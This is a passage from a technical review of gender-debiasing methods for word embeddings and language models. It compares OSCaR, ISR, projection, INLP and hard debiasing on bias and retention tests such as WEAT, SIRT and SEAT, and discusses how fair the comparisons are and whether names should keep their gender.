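| OSCaR | 7.9 | 5.0 | 10.4 | 9.3 | 9.8 |

OSCaR clearly beats the baseline on entailment and roughly equals it on contradiction. LP does slightly worse than the baseline on entailment and considerably worse on contradiction, which supports the complaint that projection is too aggressive. But INLP's pattern is similar to OSCaR's, with more than twice as much bias removed on this test and more than twice as much definitional gender lost. OSCaR removes slightly more bias relative to the definitional gender it loses, but the main difference between them here is that OSCaR is milder. INLP might be a reasonable choice for an application that can tolerate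 losing definitional gender.

The baseline makes random answers look better than they are in one respect, because random answers would also damage inferences unrelated to gender. OSCaR and LP leave those inferences almost unchanged, as their SNLI scores show.

OSCaR only slightly lowers GloVe's scores on two standard tests of embedding quality. The first compares the cosines of word pairs with human similarity ratings, and the second uses analogies such as king and queen. GloVe scored 0.697 and 0.674 before debiasing, and 0.693 and 0.670 after OSCaR. INLP scored lowest on both tests, with 0.686 and 0.663. The tests contain few gendered comparisons, so they can show that a method hasn't damaged the rest of the vocabulary, but not that it has preserved gendered meanings, such as "lady" meaning a woman. Dev gives this as a reason for introducing WEAT* and SIRT.

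### Whether the comparison was fair

The OSCaR paper's main text and supplement differ on whether HD and INLP could protect the words they were tested on. The dissertation, which reports the same GloVe results, is closer to the supplement. According to the dissertation, Dev removed the words in the occupation WEAT test and the inference templates from the two methods' training lists, leaving overlaps only with the longer list of 59 gendered words per gender. But the filtering looks incomplete, because "brother" and "sister" are still on the lists in the supplement.

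If the dissertation is right, HD and INLP had to treat some obviously gendered words as neutral, although protected lists are meant to spare such words. Anyone using HD in practice would keep "lady" on the list. In that case, some of the losses in SIRT would come from the shortened lists rather than the methods.

The separation was cleaner for OSCaR, at least on the inference test, because none of the occupations tested there were used to define its direction.

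The tables also give only one number for each result, without the spread over repeated runs. WEAT and WEAT* scores don't change if the vectors and words stay the same, but an inference model starts training from random values, so its scores can vary somewhat between runs. OSCaR's 3.5-point lead over LP on Net Entail might hold up over repeated runs, and the 9.9-point gap between INLP and OSCaR on Net Neutral very probably would. Differences of a point or two could reverse.

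### Should names keep their gender?

OSCaR compares best with its rivals on WEAT* when the test uses names, but this is a success only if embeddings should keep the association between names and gender. In *Stop! In the Name of Flaws*, Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024) argue that language researchers too readily treat names as evidence of a person's gender or race. Andrea is usually a boy's name in Italy and a girl's name in Germany, but GloVe has only one vector for "andrea". Many Chinese names lose their association with a gender when written in the Latin alphabet. Some people change their names, and others have a gender that their name doesn't suggest.

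Tools that infer gender and race from names often have high error rates. Gautam and colleagues cite a comparison of such tools with what nearly 20,000 people reported about themselves, in which the overall error rate ranged from 4.6% to 86% depending on the tool. Errors also affect some groups more than others, since a tool that offers only "male" and "female" is wrong about almost every non-binary person.

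Gautam and colleagues accept research showing that a model associates "Marius" with "he", as many people do. They object to moving from describing this association to prescribing it, because saying that models should make the association reinforces the norm. WEAT* prescribes it by treating a higher score on names as better. Gautam and colleagues also acknowledge that designers have to choose how a system should behave. In a program that resolves pronouns, keeping the association helps with most texts but misgenders some people.

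OSCaR's developers have treated gender in names differently over time. In 2019, Dev and Phillips called names "masked carriers of gender bias". In 2021, Dev, Phillips and their colleagues counted gender in names as information to preserve. By 2023, Aboagye and colleagues, again including Phillips, listed the link between gendered words and names as one to reduce, noting that people may not identify with the gender most common for their name. Their successor to OSCaR lowered the WEAT score for this link from 1.671 to 0.007. OSCaR left it at 1.566, which is an excellent result if gender in names should be preserved, as in the 2021 work, but a failure if the link should be reduced.

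The WEAT* result for names is still good evidence that OSCaR preserves gender in words that no one put on a list. On this test, OSCaR preserves more of the gender in names than any of the three methods it is compared with. But preserving gender in names is a drawback for sorting résumés, the example Dev and colleagues use to motivate OSCaR.

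## Whether one rotation leaves the concepts orthogonal

OSCaR moves each word separately, so directions recomputed from the moved words may differ from the ones it made orthogonal. Aboagye and colleagues recomputed them and found that they were usually still not orthogonal. This is the strongest technical criticism of OSCaR, and Phillips, who co-wrote the OSCaR paper, also co-wrote the paper that makes it.

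### Why rotating about the origin can fail

The rotation would work as intended if male and female words lay on opposite sides of the origin. In practice, "he" and "she" have so much in common that both lie on the same side, some distance from the origin. The words that define the other concept may lie there too.

Here is an invented case on a sheet of graph paper. The average male word is at (4, 9) and the average female word at (2, 9), so the gender direction is horizontal. Pleasant words average (4, 10) and unpleasant words (2, 8), so that direction slopes upwards at 45°. OSCaR should leave the gender direction alone and turn the other one by 45°. If each group moves like a single word at its average, the result is this:

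| Group | Before | Angle seen from the origin | Rotation | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | (4, 9) | 66° | 38° | (−2.4, 9.6) |
| Female | (2, 9) | 77° | 34° | (−3.4, 8.6) |
| Pleasant | (4, 10) | 68° | 37° | (−2.9, 10.4) |
| Unpleasant | (2, 8) | 76° | 35° | (−2.9, 7.7) |

From the origin, all four groups lie in nearly the same direction, so they all turn by nearly the same angle. Male minus female is now (1.0, 1.0) and pleasant minus unpleasant is (0.0, 2.7), and these two directions are still 45° apart. The gender direction, which was supposed to stay fixed, has turned by 44°. A second pass leaves the two directions 41° apart, which is slightly worse.

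### Moving the centre and repeating

The successor method, Iterative Subspace Rectification (ISR), takes four word lists, with A and B for the two ends of one concept and X and Y for the two ends of the other. It rotates the word vectors about a point in the middle of these lists.

1. Average the vectors in each list to get μ(A), μ(B), μ(X) and μ(Y).
2. Compute the two directions, v1 = μ(A) − μ(B) and v2 = μ(X) − μ(Y).
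3. Compute the centre, c = (μ(A) + μ(B) + μ(X) + μ(Y)) / 4.
4. Subtract c from every word vector in the vocabulary.
5. Apply OSCaR's rotation with v1 and v2.
6. Add c back to every vector.
7. Start again from step 1 with the moved words.

In the graph-paper example, c is (3, 9). From c, the male words lie to the right, the female words to the left, the pleasant words up at 45° and the unpleasant words directly opposite the pleasant ones. The rotation leaves the male and female words in place and moves the pleasant words to (3, 10.4) and the unpleasant words to (3, 7.6). The recomputed directions are (2, 0) and (0, 2.8), so one pass makes them exactly orthogonal.

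Real lists need more passes because the midpoint between male and female words differs from the midpoint between pleasant and unpleasant ones. The centre c lies halfway between these midpoints, so each pair is a little off-centre. Aboagye and colleagues ran ten passes, which took about four minutes on an ordinary processor, and they consider two to four usually enough. They have experimental evidence that the process converges, but no proof.

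### What happens to the recomputed directions

Their main example pairs gendered words with pleasant and unpleasant ones in a GloVe embedding trained on Wikipedia. They measured the WEAT score and the dot product of the recomputed directions:

| | WEAT | Dot product |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.610 | 0.029 |
| OSCaR, one pass | 0.385 | 0.128 |
| OSCaR, ten passes | 0.250 | 0.667 |
| ISR, one pass | 0.127 | 0.007 |
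| ISR, ten passes | 0.026 | 0.000 |

The dot products are probably cosines. The paper's formula doesn't scale the directions to length 1, but its value of 0.82 for gendered words and names is close to the cosine of 0.80 that Dev found for a similar pair. If so, the directions start 88° apart and are 83° apart after OSCaR's single pass and 48° apart after ten. OSCaR is supposed to separate the concepts, but it moved them closer together.

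But this is an unusual case, because the two directions were almost orthogonal to begin with. In the appendix, Aboagye and colleagues give dot products for eight pairs of concepts, with about 100 words per list:

| Pair | Unchanged | OSCaR, 1 pass | OSCaR, 10 passes | ISR, 1 pass | ISR, 10 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gendered words, pleasantness | 0.073 | 0.135 | 0.680 | 0.025 | 0.000 |
| Gendered words, career–family | 0.372 | 0.162 | 0.531 | 0.205 | 0.001 |
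| Gendered words, names | 0.824 | 0.697 | 0.234 | 0.559 | 0.002 |
| Gendered words, achievement–anxiety | 0.190 | 0.034 | 0.714 | 0.050 | 0.000 |
| Names, pleasantness | 0.125 | 0.039 | 0.798 | 0.051 | 0.000 |
| Names, career–family | 0.461 | 0.061 | 0.451 | 0.168 | 0.000 |
| Career–family, pleasantness | 0.145 | 0.059 | 0.563 | 0.051 | 0.000 |
| Career–family, achievement–anxiety | 0.327 | 0.152 | 0.697 | 0.096 | 0.000 |

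One pass of OSCaR brought the directions closer to orthogonal for seven of the eight pairs, and raised the dot product only for gendered words with pleasantness. It did better than one pass of ISR on four of the eight, so centring doesn't always make a single rotation more accurate. Centring helps by making the rotation safe to repeat. Repeating OSCaR left six of the eight pairs further from orthogonal than they were at the start, while repeating ISR brought all eight dot products practically to zero.

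These experiments use differences between group averages, and Aboagye and colleagues don't report a recomputed angle for the two directions that Dev and colleagues used. The result might differ for those directions, because an uncentred principal component describes a line through the origin. Occupation words would tend to lie near that line and turn by about the intended angle. "He" and "she" could still turn together, as in the graph-paper example, so I expect the problem would shrink but not disappear.

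### Why a WEAT score near zero was to be expected

ISR's WEAT score of 0.026 looks like a large improvement on OSCaR's 0.385. But when the test uses the same words as the method, WEAT measures almost exactly what ISR sets to zero. Scale every word vector to length 1 and write m(X) for the average of the scaled vectors in X. The top half of the WEAT formula is then

⟨m(X) − m(Y), m(A) − m(B)⟩

This score is the dot product of two differences between group averages. ISR sets the same dot product to zero, but with the vectors at their original lengths. A low score on the training words therefore confirms that the algorithm worked as intended, but is little evidence about other words.

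Even with this advantage, ISR had the lowest score on only five of seven pairs of short, hand-picked lists. One exception was the association of European American and African American names with pleasantness, where HD reduced the score from 1.321 to 0.052 and ISR reduced it to 0.168.

### Testing on words the method hasn't seen

Aboagye and colleagues also ran the more demanding test. They split each long list at random, debiased with one half, measured WEAT on the other half, and averaged the results over ten splits. "OSCaR ×10" is OSCaR repeated ten times:

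| Pair | Unchanged | LP | HD | INLP | OSCaR | OSCaR ×10 | ISR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gendered words, pleasantness | 0.331 | 0.033 | 0.277 | 0.109 | 0.103 | 0.087 | 0.087 |
| Gendered words, career–family | 0.908 | 0.611 | 0.663 | 0.184 | 0.540 | 0.366 | 0.373 |
| Gendered words, names | 1.680 | 1.307 | 1.157 | 0.751 | 1.579 | 0.579 | 1.076 |
| Gendered words, achievement–anxiety | 0.803 | 0.335 | 0.506 | 0.176 | 0.334 | 0.293 | 0.353 |
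| Names, pleasantness | 1.043 | 0.077 | 0.031 | 0.190 | 0.170 | 0.188 | 0.214 |
| Names, career–family | 1.662 | 0.245 | 0.278 | 0.397 | 0.090 | 0.036 | 0.443 |
| Career–family, pleasantness | 0.890 | 0.042 | 0.125 | 0.109 | 0.122 | 0.084 | 0.035 |
| Career–family, achievement–anxiety | 1.534 | 0.099 | 0.146 | 0.154 | 0.316 | 0.191 | 0.383 |

ISR no longer leads, ranking first on only one of the eight pairs. It scores better than a single pass of OSCaR on four pairs and worse on the other four. For names and career–family, ISR scored 0.005 on the words it was fitted to but 0.443 on new words, where OSCaR scored 0.090. Averaged over the eight pairs, repeated OSCaR does best at 0.23, followed by INLP at 0.26, LP at 0.34, ISR at 0.37, HD at 0.40 and OSCaR at 0.41.

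Aboagye and colleagues write in their summary that repeated OSCaR is almost always the best method where ISR isn't. But in their table, that holds for only two of the seven pairs where ISR isn't best. Some form of projection does best on the other five.

The scores also vary a lot across splits, which the averages don't show. On the one pair that ISR won, its scores averaged 0.035 across the ten splits, with a standard deviation of 0.53. Positive and negative scores must have cancelled out, and on a typical split ISR must have left a clear association in one direction or the other. Its scores varied more than OSCaR's on six of the eight pairs.

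Aboagye and colleagues suspect that splitting the lists is partly to blame, since words aren't interchangeable and a half without "he" may represent maleness badly. This is plausible, and the long lists are also messy, with "boyfriend", "fiance" and "husbands" appearing as both male and female words and "mother" as both a female word and a family word. But every method used these lists, and ISR lost more than most. Kresin and colleagues found that WEAT associations are spread over many directions, which suggests that a plane fitted closely to one set of words may miss part of the association in the next set.

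The number of training words matters too. In an experiment without a train/test split, ISR's WEAT score for gender and pleasantness fell from about 0.14 with 20 words per list to about 0.01 with 60, then stayed fairly stable up to 120. OSCaR's original lists have two and ten words.

### What repetition costs

Repeated OSCaR looks best on bias removal alone, but it also loses gender information worth keeping. On SWEAT, the retention test, one pass of OSCaR only lowered the score for gendered words from 1.767 to 1.587, but ten passes lowered it to 0.642, almost as far as INLP did. ISR left the score practically unchanged, at 1.768.

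An analogy test called SemBias gives similar results. Each question involves matching he–she to one of four word pairs, and the correct answer is the only pair that differs in gender by definition, such as waiter–waitress. Accuracy was 80% for the unchanged embedding, 82% after OSCaR and 88% after ISR. After repeated OSCaR it was 28%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

ISR's retention is excellent, but its scores on the three versions of WEAT* (1.885, 1.918 and 1.927) are all higher than the unchanged embedding's. The average size of the he − she component in the 50,000 most frequent words also rose, from 0.044 to 0.073, whereas OSCaR lowered it to 0.038. Aboagye and colleagues don't count this against ISR, because "grandma" ought to stay close to "she". That would explain why the average didn't fall, but not why it rose by two thirds. The rise suggests that ISR makes many words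 more gendered along this direction.

Concepts are also harder to preserve when they overlap initially. When Aboagye and colleagues used ISR to separate gendered words, first names and pleasantness from one another, the SWEAT score for gendered words fell to 1.103, and the score for names fell from 1.904 to 1.592. The directions for gendered words and names initially had a dot product of 0.82, so separating them required a rotation large enough to distort both.

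### Three concepts, and concepts with one list

For three concepts, ISR uses six word lists and centres the data on the average of all six means. It first rotates the pair of directions closest to orthogonal, then rotates the third direction away from its projection onto the plane of the first two. Both rotations should happen in each pass, because finishing one before starting the other doesn't work as well.

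Aboagye and colleagues tried this on gendered words, pleasantness, and names common in the United States or Mexico. The WEAT score between names and pleasantness fell from 1.151 to 0.142 after five passes, and all three dot products fell below 0.006. SWEAT scores barely changed. Five more passes brought the dot products to zero or nearly zero, but the WEAT score only fell to 0.135, so orthogonal directions don't guarantee a WEAT score of zero even on the training words.

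Once the directions are orthogonal, one can rotate the coordinate axes to match them without changing any distance or cosine. One number in each vector then represents gender, another represents pleasantness, and the rest hold everything else. A program that sorts résumés could ignore the gender number, and one that resolves pronouns could use it. Ignoring that number is the same as projecting out the gender direction, so the résumé program would still lose definitional gender, but it would lose nothing along the pleasantness direction. In slides from August 2023, Aboagye and colleagues list a follow-up paper on giving whole classes their own coordinates.

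None of this directly covers OSCaR's original use, because occupation has no opposite list. For such concepts, Aboagye and colleagues tried the version of ISR closest to OSCaR, which represents each concept by the line of its first principal component. The centre is the midpoint between the two lines at their closest points. The dot product again went to zero. Changes in bias were harder to measure because WEAT and SWEAT both need two contrasting lists per concept, and the researchers left that question to future work, so this version of ISR has the least evidence.

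### Rotation methods since 2023

Later researchers have continued to work on alternatives to projection, mostly for models that place images and text in one space. Gerych, Parent and colleagues (2026), in *Wring Out the Bias*, give a new argument against projection. Removing part of a vector makes it shorter, and since cosines divide by length, every remaining association grows. If v is the vector and Pv the part removed, an association with an unrelated concept grows by the factor

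|v| / |v − Pv|

If a vector of length 1 has a part of length 0.6 removed, the rest has length 0.8, and the other associations become 25% stronger. If the removed part has length 0.1, they become only 0.5% stronger, so the effect is probably small for most words in GloVe.

OSCaR avoids this problem because it preserves each vector's length. Its rotation doesn't change a word's cosine with any direction perpendicular to the plane. ISR instead preserves each word's distance from the centre c, so a word's length and its associations with directions outside the plane can change a little.

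WRING, the method that Gerych and colleagues propose, also preserves length. Unlike OSCaR, it rotates each embedding to make it equally similar to every group within one concept, such as male and female, and it needs no second concept. Gerych and colleagues mention neither OSCaR nor ISR in their review of related work. *IsoAct* (2026) describes another debiasing method, based on transformations that preserve distances, and compares it with three other methods, but not with OSCaR or ISR. Only ISR's developers appear to have published a comparison of OSCaR and ISR.

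## Results in contextual language models

Models like BERT and RoBERTa compute a new vector for "nurse" in every sentence, so OSCaR has no single vector to rotate. Dev and colleagues therefore rotate only the input vectors, which don't depend on context, before fine-tuning the model. In their bias test of RoBERTa, OSCaR did better than competing methods, but an earlier run of the same comparison gave a much smaller improvement, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

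### Why only the input layer

The input vectors come from a fixed table with one entry per token (a word or part of a word). Each later layer recomputes every token's vector using information from the rest of the sentence. In "The nurse said he was tired", the final vector for "nurse" can include information from "he". The base version of BERT has 12 of these layers, and each vector has 768 numbers.

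Before developing OSCaR, Dev used linear projection to find out which layers of a contextual model have to be changed to reduce bias. The first experiments used ELMo, a three-layer contextual model from 2018 whose first layer gives each word the same vector in every sentence.

It takes more work to find a gender direction in ELMo's other two layers, because "he" and "she" have no fixed vectors there. Dev ran a million sentences through the model and averaged each word's vectors over all its occurrences. This gave a clear gender direction in every layer, with the next-strongest direction less than half as strong. The table shows what happened to Net Neutral, the average probability of the correct answer "neutral", when Dev removed either the relevant direction or a random one:

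| Where and what | Unchanged | Direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, all layers, gender | 0.417 | 0.423 | 0.428 |
| ELMo, first layer, gender | 0.417 | 0.488 | 0.414 |
| ELMo, first layer, nationality | 0.698 | 0.624 | – |
| ELMo, first layer, religion | 0.635 | 0.551 | – |
| BERT, input table, gender, test only | 0.421 | 0.396 | 0.398 |
| BERT, input table, gender, fine-tuning and test | 0.421 | 0.516 | 0.338 |

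Removing gender from all three ELMo layers did no better than removing random directions. Removing it from only the first layer worked well. The share of sentence pairs that the model rated "neutral" with a probability above 70% rose from 6.3% to 36.4%.

Changing only the first layer helped more than changing all three, possibly because the order of operations differed. In the all-layers experiment, Dev projected the results after ELMo had computed every layer from the original vectors. By then, the later layers could have spread gender information into other directions. In the first-layer experiment, Dev projected before ELMo computed its other layers, so those layers worked from the changed vectors.

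The first-layer approach failed for nationality and religion. Each test pairs a sentence containing a judgement, such as "The evil person crashed a car", with one naming a group, such as "The French person crashed a car", and the right answer is again "neutral". Projection made the model less neutral for both nationality and religion, although the same operation on GloVe had raised Net Neutral from 0.713 to 0.808 for nationality and from 0.710 to 0.794 for religion. Dev tried finding the directions in other ways, including from the names of countries and religions and even from the test words themselves, but none raised neutrality above its original level. Dev suggests, among other explanations, that ELMo's later layers may reintroduce the bias from context.

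With BERT, Dev tested only gender, because BERT splits words like "Kosovar" into fragments, leaving no obvious vector for computing a nationality direction. Projecting the gender direction out of the embedding table only at test time, after ordinary fine-tuning, slightly lowered neutrality. Doing so during both fine-tuning and testing raised neutrality to 0.516, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary inference questions.

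In the last column of the BERT results, where Dev fine-tuned the model with a random direction removed, Net Neutral averaged 0.338 over eight repetitions, compared with 0.421 for the unchanged model. Dev describes the effect of random directions as negligible, but a 20% drop is not negligible. Removing one random direction out of 768 should hardly matter, so scores probably vary a lot between fine-tuning runs, and the unchanged model's score was probably high by chance. If so, projection helped more than the table suggests, but a single run is also weak evidence for small differences between methods.

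### OSCaR in RoBERTa

Dev and colleagues applied all four methods to the input embedding table of RoBERTa's base version, fine-tuned the model on SNLI and ran the same tests as for GloVe. Their version of INLP changes only the input embedding table, whereas INLP's developers normally applied it to a model's output for a particular task. The table below gives the results as percentages and includes Net Neutral from the earlier version of the experiment in Dev's dissertation.

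| | Net Neutral, 2020 | Net Neutral, 2021 | Fraction Neutral, 2021 | Net Entail, 2021 | Net Contradict, 2021 | SNLI test F1, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, unchanged | 36.4 | 34.9 | 32.1 | 94.9 | 97.4 | 90.5 |
| LP | 48.1 | 48.9 | 41.8 | 95.9 | 98.9 | 90.8 |
| HD | 40.3 | 45.0 | 35.6 | 95.1 | 98.7 | 90.5 |
| INLP, input table | 36.6 | 42.8 | 44.0 | 92.8 | 95.4 | 90.8 |
| OSCaR | 47.4 | 56.6 | 58.8 | 95.1 | 99.4 | 90.7 |

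In the 2021 results, OSCaR raised Net Neutral by 21.7 points, compared with 7.9 points in GloVe. It did not measurably lower scores on SIRT, the test of definitional gender that gives the Net Entail and Net Contradict scores. A model that answered "neutral" to a random third of all questions would reach the same Net Neutral, but its Net Entail would fall by about 32 points. With OSCaR, Net Entail rose by 0.2 points, so the model must have become more neutral mainly where neutral was the right answer.

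Dev and colleagues attribute the good retention to RoBERTa's later layers, which learn contextual information of their own. This is plausible, since those layers were trained on many sentences about women that contain "matriarch" and can recover the word's gender even from an altered input vector. The same mechanism could also help them recover a stereotype about nurses.

The 2020 results are less impressive. OSCaR raised Net Neutral by 11 points, slightly less than projection did, and lowered Net Contradict from 97.2% to 92.3%. That is still a good tradeoff, because answering "neutral" at random often enough to get the same gain would have lowered Net Contradict by about 17 points. But these results give no reason to prefer OSCaR to projection on the bias test.

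OSCaR's score was 9.2 points higher in 2021 than in 2020. One would expect the opposite, because by Dev's account OSCaR stayed active throughout fine-tuning in 2020, while in 2021 training could undo it. Variation between runs or changes in the software may explain some of the difference. HD and INLP were applied once, before fine-tuning, in both years, and their scores still differ by 4.7 and 6.2 points. Even the unchanged model has three different scores, including 33.8% in the supplement to the 2021 paper.

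In 2021, OSCaR led projection by 7.7 points on Net Neutral, which is not much more than these differences. No spread over repeated runs is reported for either experiment. The improvement over unchanged RoBERTa is better supported because it appears in both experiments. The size of that improvement may depend on the training data. Dev and colleagues found that unchanged RoBERTa had a Net Neutral of only 1.4% when they fine-tuned it on MultiNLI, and they didn't test OSCaR in that setting.

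In 2021, fine-tuning could alter the embedding table, but it evidently didn't erase the effect of the earlier changes to it. Dev had blamed such erasure for INLP's poor result in 2020, but in 2021 projection and OSCaR were no better protected from it than INLP. Fine-tuning usually takes small steps (Dev's BERT experiments used a learning rate of 0.00003 and three passes through the data), so the table may not change very much.

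It is also unclear how OSCaR treats job titles that RoBERTa splits into fragments. Dev and colleagues don't mention whether the ten occupation seed words are whole tokens. The test includes jobs as rare as "cryptographer" and "zookeeper", which RoBERTa's vocabulary is unlikely to contain whole. OSCaR rotates each fragment according to its own position, and a fragment such as "crypt" may be only weakly related to the occupation direction. OSCaR could therefore affect common job titles more than rare ones, but the published averages don't separate the two groups.

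Aboagye and colleagues later ran the same test with ISR, OSCaR's successor, which centres the vectors and repeats the rotation. They derived the occupation direction from ten stereotypically male and ten stereotypically female jobs instead of a single list. Net Neutral was 56.2% and Fraction Neutral 57.8%, both slightly below OSCaR's 2021 scores, while all four SIRT scores were at least 97.4%. These results support the idea that rotating the input table can bring RoBERTa to about this level. They also suggest that making the two directions exactly orthogonal, ISR's main advantage in GloVe, makes little difference after fine-tuning. The comparison takes the other methods' figures from the OSCaR paper, so it doesn't include a second run of OSCaR.

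### Classifying occupations from biographies

Dev and colleagues also tested RoBERTa without fine-tuning it, using an experiment from the developers of INLP. A classifier reads short biographies and identifies each person's occupation. For each occupation, one computes the difference between the share of women and the share of men whom the classifier identifies correctly. The gap score combines these differences by squaring them, averaging the squares and taking the square root. Three occupations with differences of 0.3, −0.1 and 0.1, for example, would give

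√((0.09 + 0.01 + 0.01) / 3) = 0.19

Unchanged RoBERTa also scored 0.19. OSCaR lowered this to 0.14, projection to 0.15, INLP to 0.13 and HD to 0.18. The differences among the best three are too small to rank them, especially after rounding. Dev and colleagues don't report how many occupations the classifier got right after debiasing, which matters because a classifier that became less accurate for everyone could also have a smaller gap.

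Changing the input table seems to help when some part of the system learns from the changed vectors, which would explain why this result differs from that of the BERT experiment. In the biography experiment, the classifier learns from the outputs of the already changed model. In the BERT experiment, Dev changed the table only at test time, after the model had finished learning, and the change didn't help.

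### Testing sentence vectors

In 2023, Aboagye and colleagues instead rotated the vectors from a model's last layer. They measured the effect with the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), which applies the WEAT formula to simple sentences such as "This is a nurse". Each sentence's vector is the average of its tokens' vectors in the last layer.

The evaluation used six versions of SEAT, which test whether male words or names are closer to career than to family, to maths than to arts, and to science than to arts. The summary score is the average of the six results, ignoring their signs, so lower is better. The evaluation covered ISR and the repeated form of OSCaR, but not the single rotation that Dev and colleagues proposed.

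| | BERT | ALBERT | RoBERTa | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.620 | 0.623 | 0.940 | 0.113 |
| More training on gender-swapped text | 0.722 | 0.953 | 0.880 | 0.480 |
| More dropout in training | 0.765 | 0.697 | 1.074 | 0.476 |
| Projection of sentence vectors | 0.434 | 0.352 | 0.846 | 0.251 |
| INLP | 0.204 | 0.345 | 0.823 | 0.119 |
| OSCaR, repeated | 1.056 | 0.356 | 0.603 | 0.234 |
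| ISR | 0.190 | 0.323 | 0.385 | 0.138 |

(ALBERT is a smaller relative of BERT, GPT-2 is a text generator that OpenAI released in 2019, and dropout means randomly switching off parts of a network during training.)

Repeated OSCaR helped with ALBERT and RoBERTa but made BERT much worse. The individual results for BERT, where a positive score means the usual stereotype, show what went wrong:

| Test on BERT | Unchanged | OSCaR, repeated | ISR |
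|---|---|---|---|
| Career–family, gendered words | 0.931 | 0.931 | 0.048 |
| Career–family, names | 0.090 | 0.078 | −0.264 |
| Maths–arts, gendered words | −0.124 | −1.447 | −0.253 |
| Maths–arts, names | 0.937 | −1.178 | −0.035 |
| Science–arts, gendered words | 0.783 | −1.210 | 0.243 |
| Science–arts, names | 0.858 | −1.491 | 0.295 |

Repeated OSCaR left the career–family scores almost unchanged. It overcorrected on the other four tests, so that BERT's vectors associated maths and science strongly with women. A likely cause is that OSCaR rotates vectors about the origin. "This is a nurse" and "This is a man" share most of their words, so their vectors probably lie close together and far from the origin. ISR centres the vectors, which would explain why it avoids the problem.

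ISR has the lowest average for every model except GPT-2, although its lead over INLP is clear only for RoBERTa. The comparison also favoured ISR over INLP and projection, because ISR used word lists for career, maths and the other subjects of the tests as well as for gender. Aboagye and colleagues built these lists from the 50 words closest to each of the tests' own short lists. They regard this as a fair separation between training and test words, but handling new words on the same subjects is easier than generalising to new subjects.

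Every method raised GPT-2's SEAT score. There was little association to remove, and Aboagye and colleagues suspect that scores this low are within the noise of the test. But a low SEAT score doesn't mean that GPT-2 writes unbiased text. SEAT measures the same last-layer vectors that the rotation changes, and in the ELMo experiment, removing a clear gender direction from the model's vectors didn't make its inferences more neutral.

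### More recent models

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, used INLP to find gender directions in CLIP, a model that places images and text in one space. They found the directions from labelled photographs of faces rather than from words like "he" and "she". A linear classifier could identify the gender label of a face from its unchanged CLIP vector 94.7% of the time. Removing one direction lowered its accuracy only to 92.9%, while removing five lowered it to 67.7% and removing ten to 59.3%, compared with 50% for guessing.

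Removing more directions can damage other information. When Zhao and colleagues removed ten age directions, the classifier's accuracy fell to 55.5% for gender and from 71.4% to 30.8% for race. They settled on five directions for their practical tests and added back a constant neutral component to limit the damage.

Bias in the output of an image generator fell by much less than the classifier's accuracy on CLIP vectors. Zhao and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion XL for ten pictures of a person in each of 83 occupations, without specifying a gender. On average across occupations, the more common gender made up 83.3% of the pictures before debiasing and 78.7% after. Choosing each person's gender by coin toss would give about 62%, because ten tosses usually split unevenly. The image generator has also learned from its own training pictures, which may be why changing the vectors had only a modest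 effect.

Zhao and colleagues compare their method with four others, but not with OSCaR, and the work on WRING and IsoAct does not include OSCaR either. These studies therefore provide no evidence about how well OSCaR works in newer models. The CLIP result is a reason for caution, because OSCaR represents gender with one direction, and a single direction accounted for very little of the gender information in CLIP.

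For models that write text, a test would also have to look at what they produce. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues include measures based on embeddings, word probabilities and generated text in their software package. One of the probability measures gives the model a sentence with a blank, such as "___ is an engineer", and compares the probabilities of "he" and "she". To correct for one pronoun being more common overall, it divides each probability by the pronoun's probability when the occupation is blank too:

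score = log(p(he) / prior(he)) − log(p(she) / prior(she))

If the probabilities are 0.6 for "he" and 0.1 for "she", and the priors are 0.5 and 0.2, the score is log 1.2 − log 0.5, or about 0.88. A score of zero would mean "engineer" favours neither pronoun. Neither Dev and colleagues nor Aboagye and colleagues report this kind of test or a test on generated text.

The 2021 RoBERTa figures don't show how OSCaR would work in current chatbots. They come from a small model that Dev and colleagues fine-tuned for one task after changing its input embedding table, whereas people mostly use chatbots by writing instructions, without further training. When Dev changed BERT's table after training, the model became no more neutral. Some language models also use the same table to choose the next word, so rotating it could directly change what they write. Using OSCaR on such a model would probably require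 training it further with the rotation in place, then measuring its bias and general abilities again.

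## Whether the remaining gender information can still carry bias

OSCaR deliberately leaves gender in the embedding. Researchers who favour erasing it argue that a model can misuse any information it can recover. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) reason in *LEACE* that if no classifier of a sufficiently powerful kind can predict gender from the vectors, a model that reads those vectors can't use gender either. Dev and colleagues reply that such a model also can't work out that a matriarch is a woman. Both arguments are sound, so the dispute depends on how much bias gets through in practice when gender stays, and on whether erasure actually removes gender.

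### Stereotyped words still cluster after projection

The best-known evidence on erasure comes from *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019), which examined two debiased embeddings, the Google News embedding after hard debiasing (HD) and GN-GloVe. GN-GloVe is a 2018 variant of GloVe whose training pushes most gender information into the last number of each vector, so that users can drop that number.

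Gonen and Goldberg set aside words that are gendered by definition and measured how far each remaining word had leaned along he − she before debiasing. They ran k-means, which groups nearby vectors without using gender labels, on the 500 words that leaned most towards each gender. They also trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 strongly leaning words and tested it on 4,000 others, and they correlated each word's original lean with the number of male-leaning words among its nearest neighbours.

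| | Google News | After HD | GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match original lean | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier, new words | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| Correlation with neighbours, all words | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Correlation with neighbours, professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

After debiasing, "nurse" is no longer closer to explicitly female words than to male ones, but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", because gender contributes little to those similarities. Suppose "nurse" and "receptionist" have vectors of length 1, a cosine of 0.5, and a gender component of −0.2 each. Gender then contributes only 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 to their dot product. Projection lowers the dot product to 0.46 and each squared length to 0.96, so the cosine only falls from 0.5 to 0.46/0.96, or about 0.48.

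Gonen and Goldberg think the associations among gender-stereotyped words matter more than analogies about "he" and "she", which they call "party tricks". A résumé-screening program could learn from past decisions to prefer some male-stereotyped words, then extend the preference to others, even if it isn't given applicants' gender.

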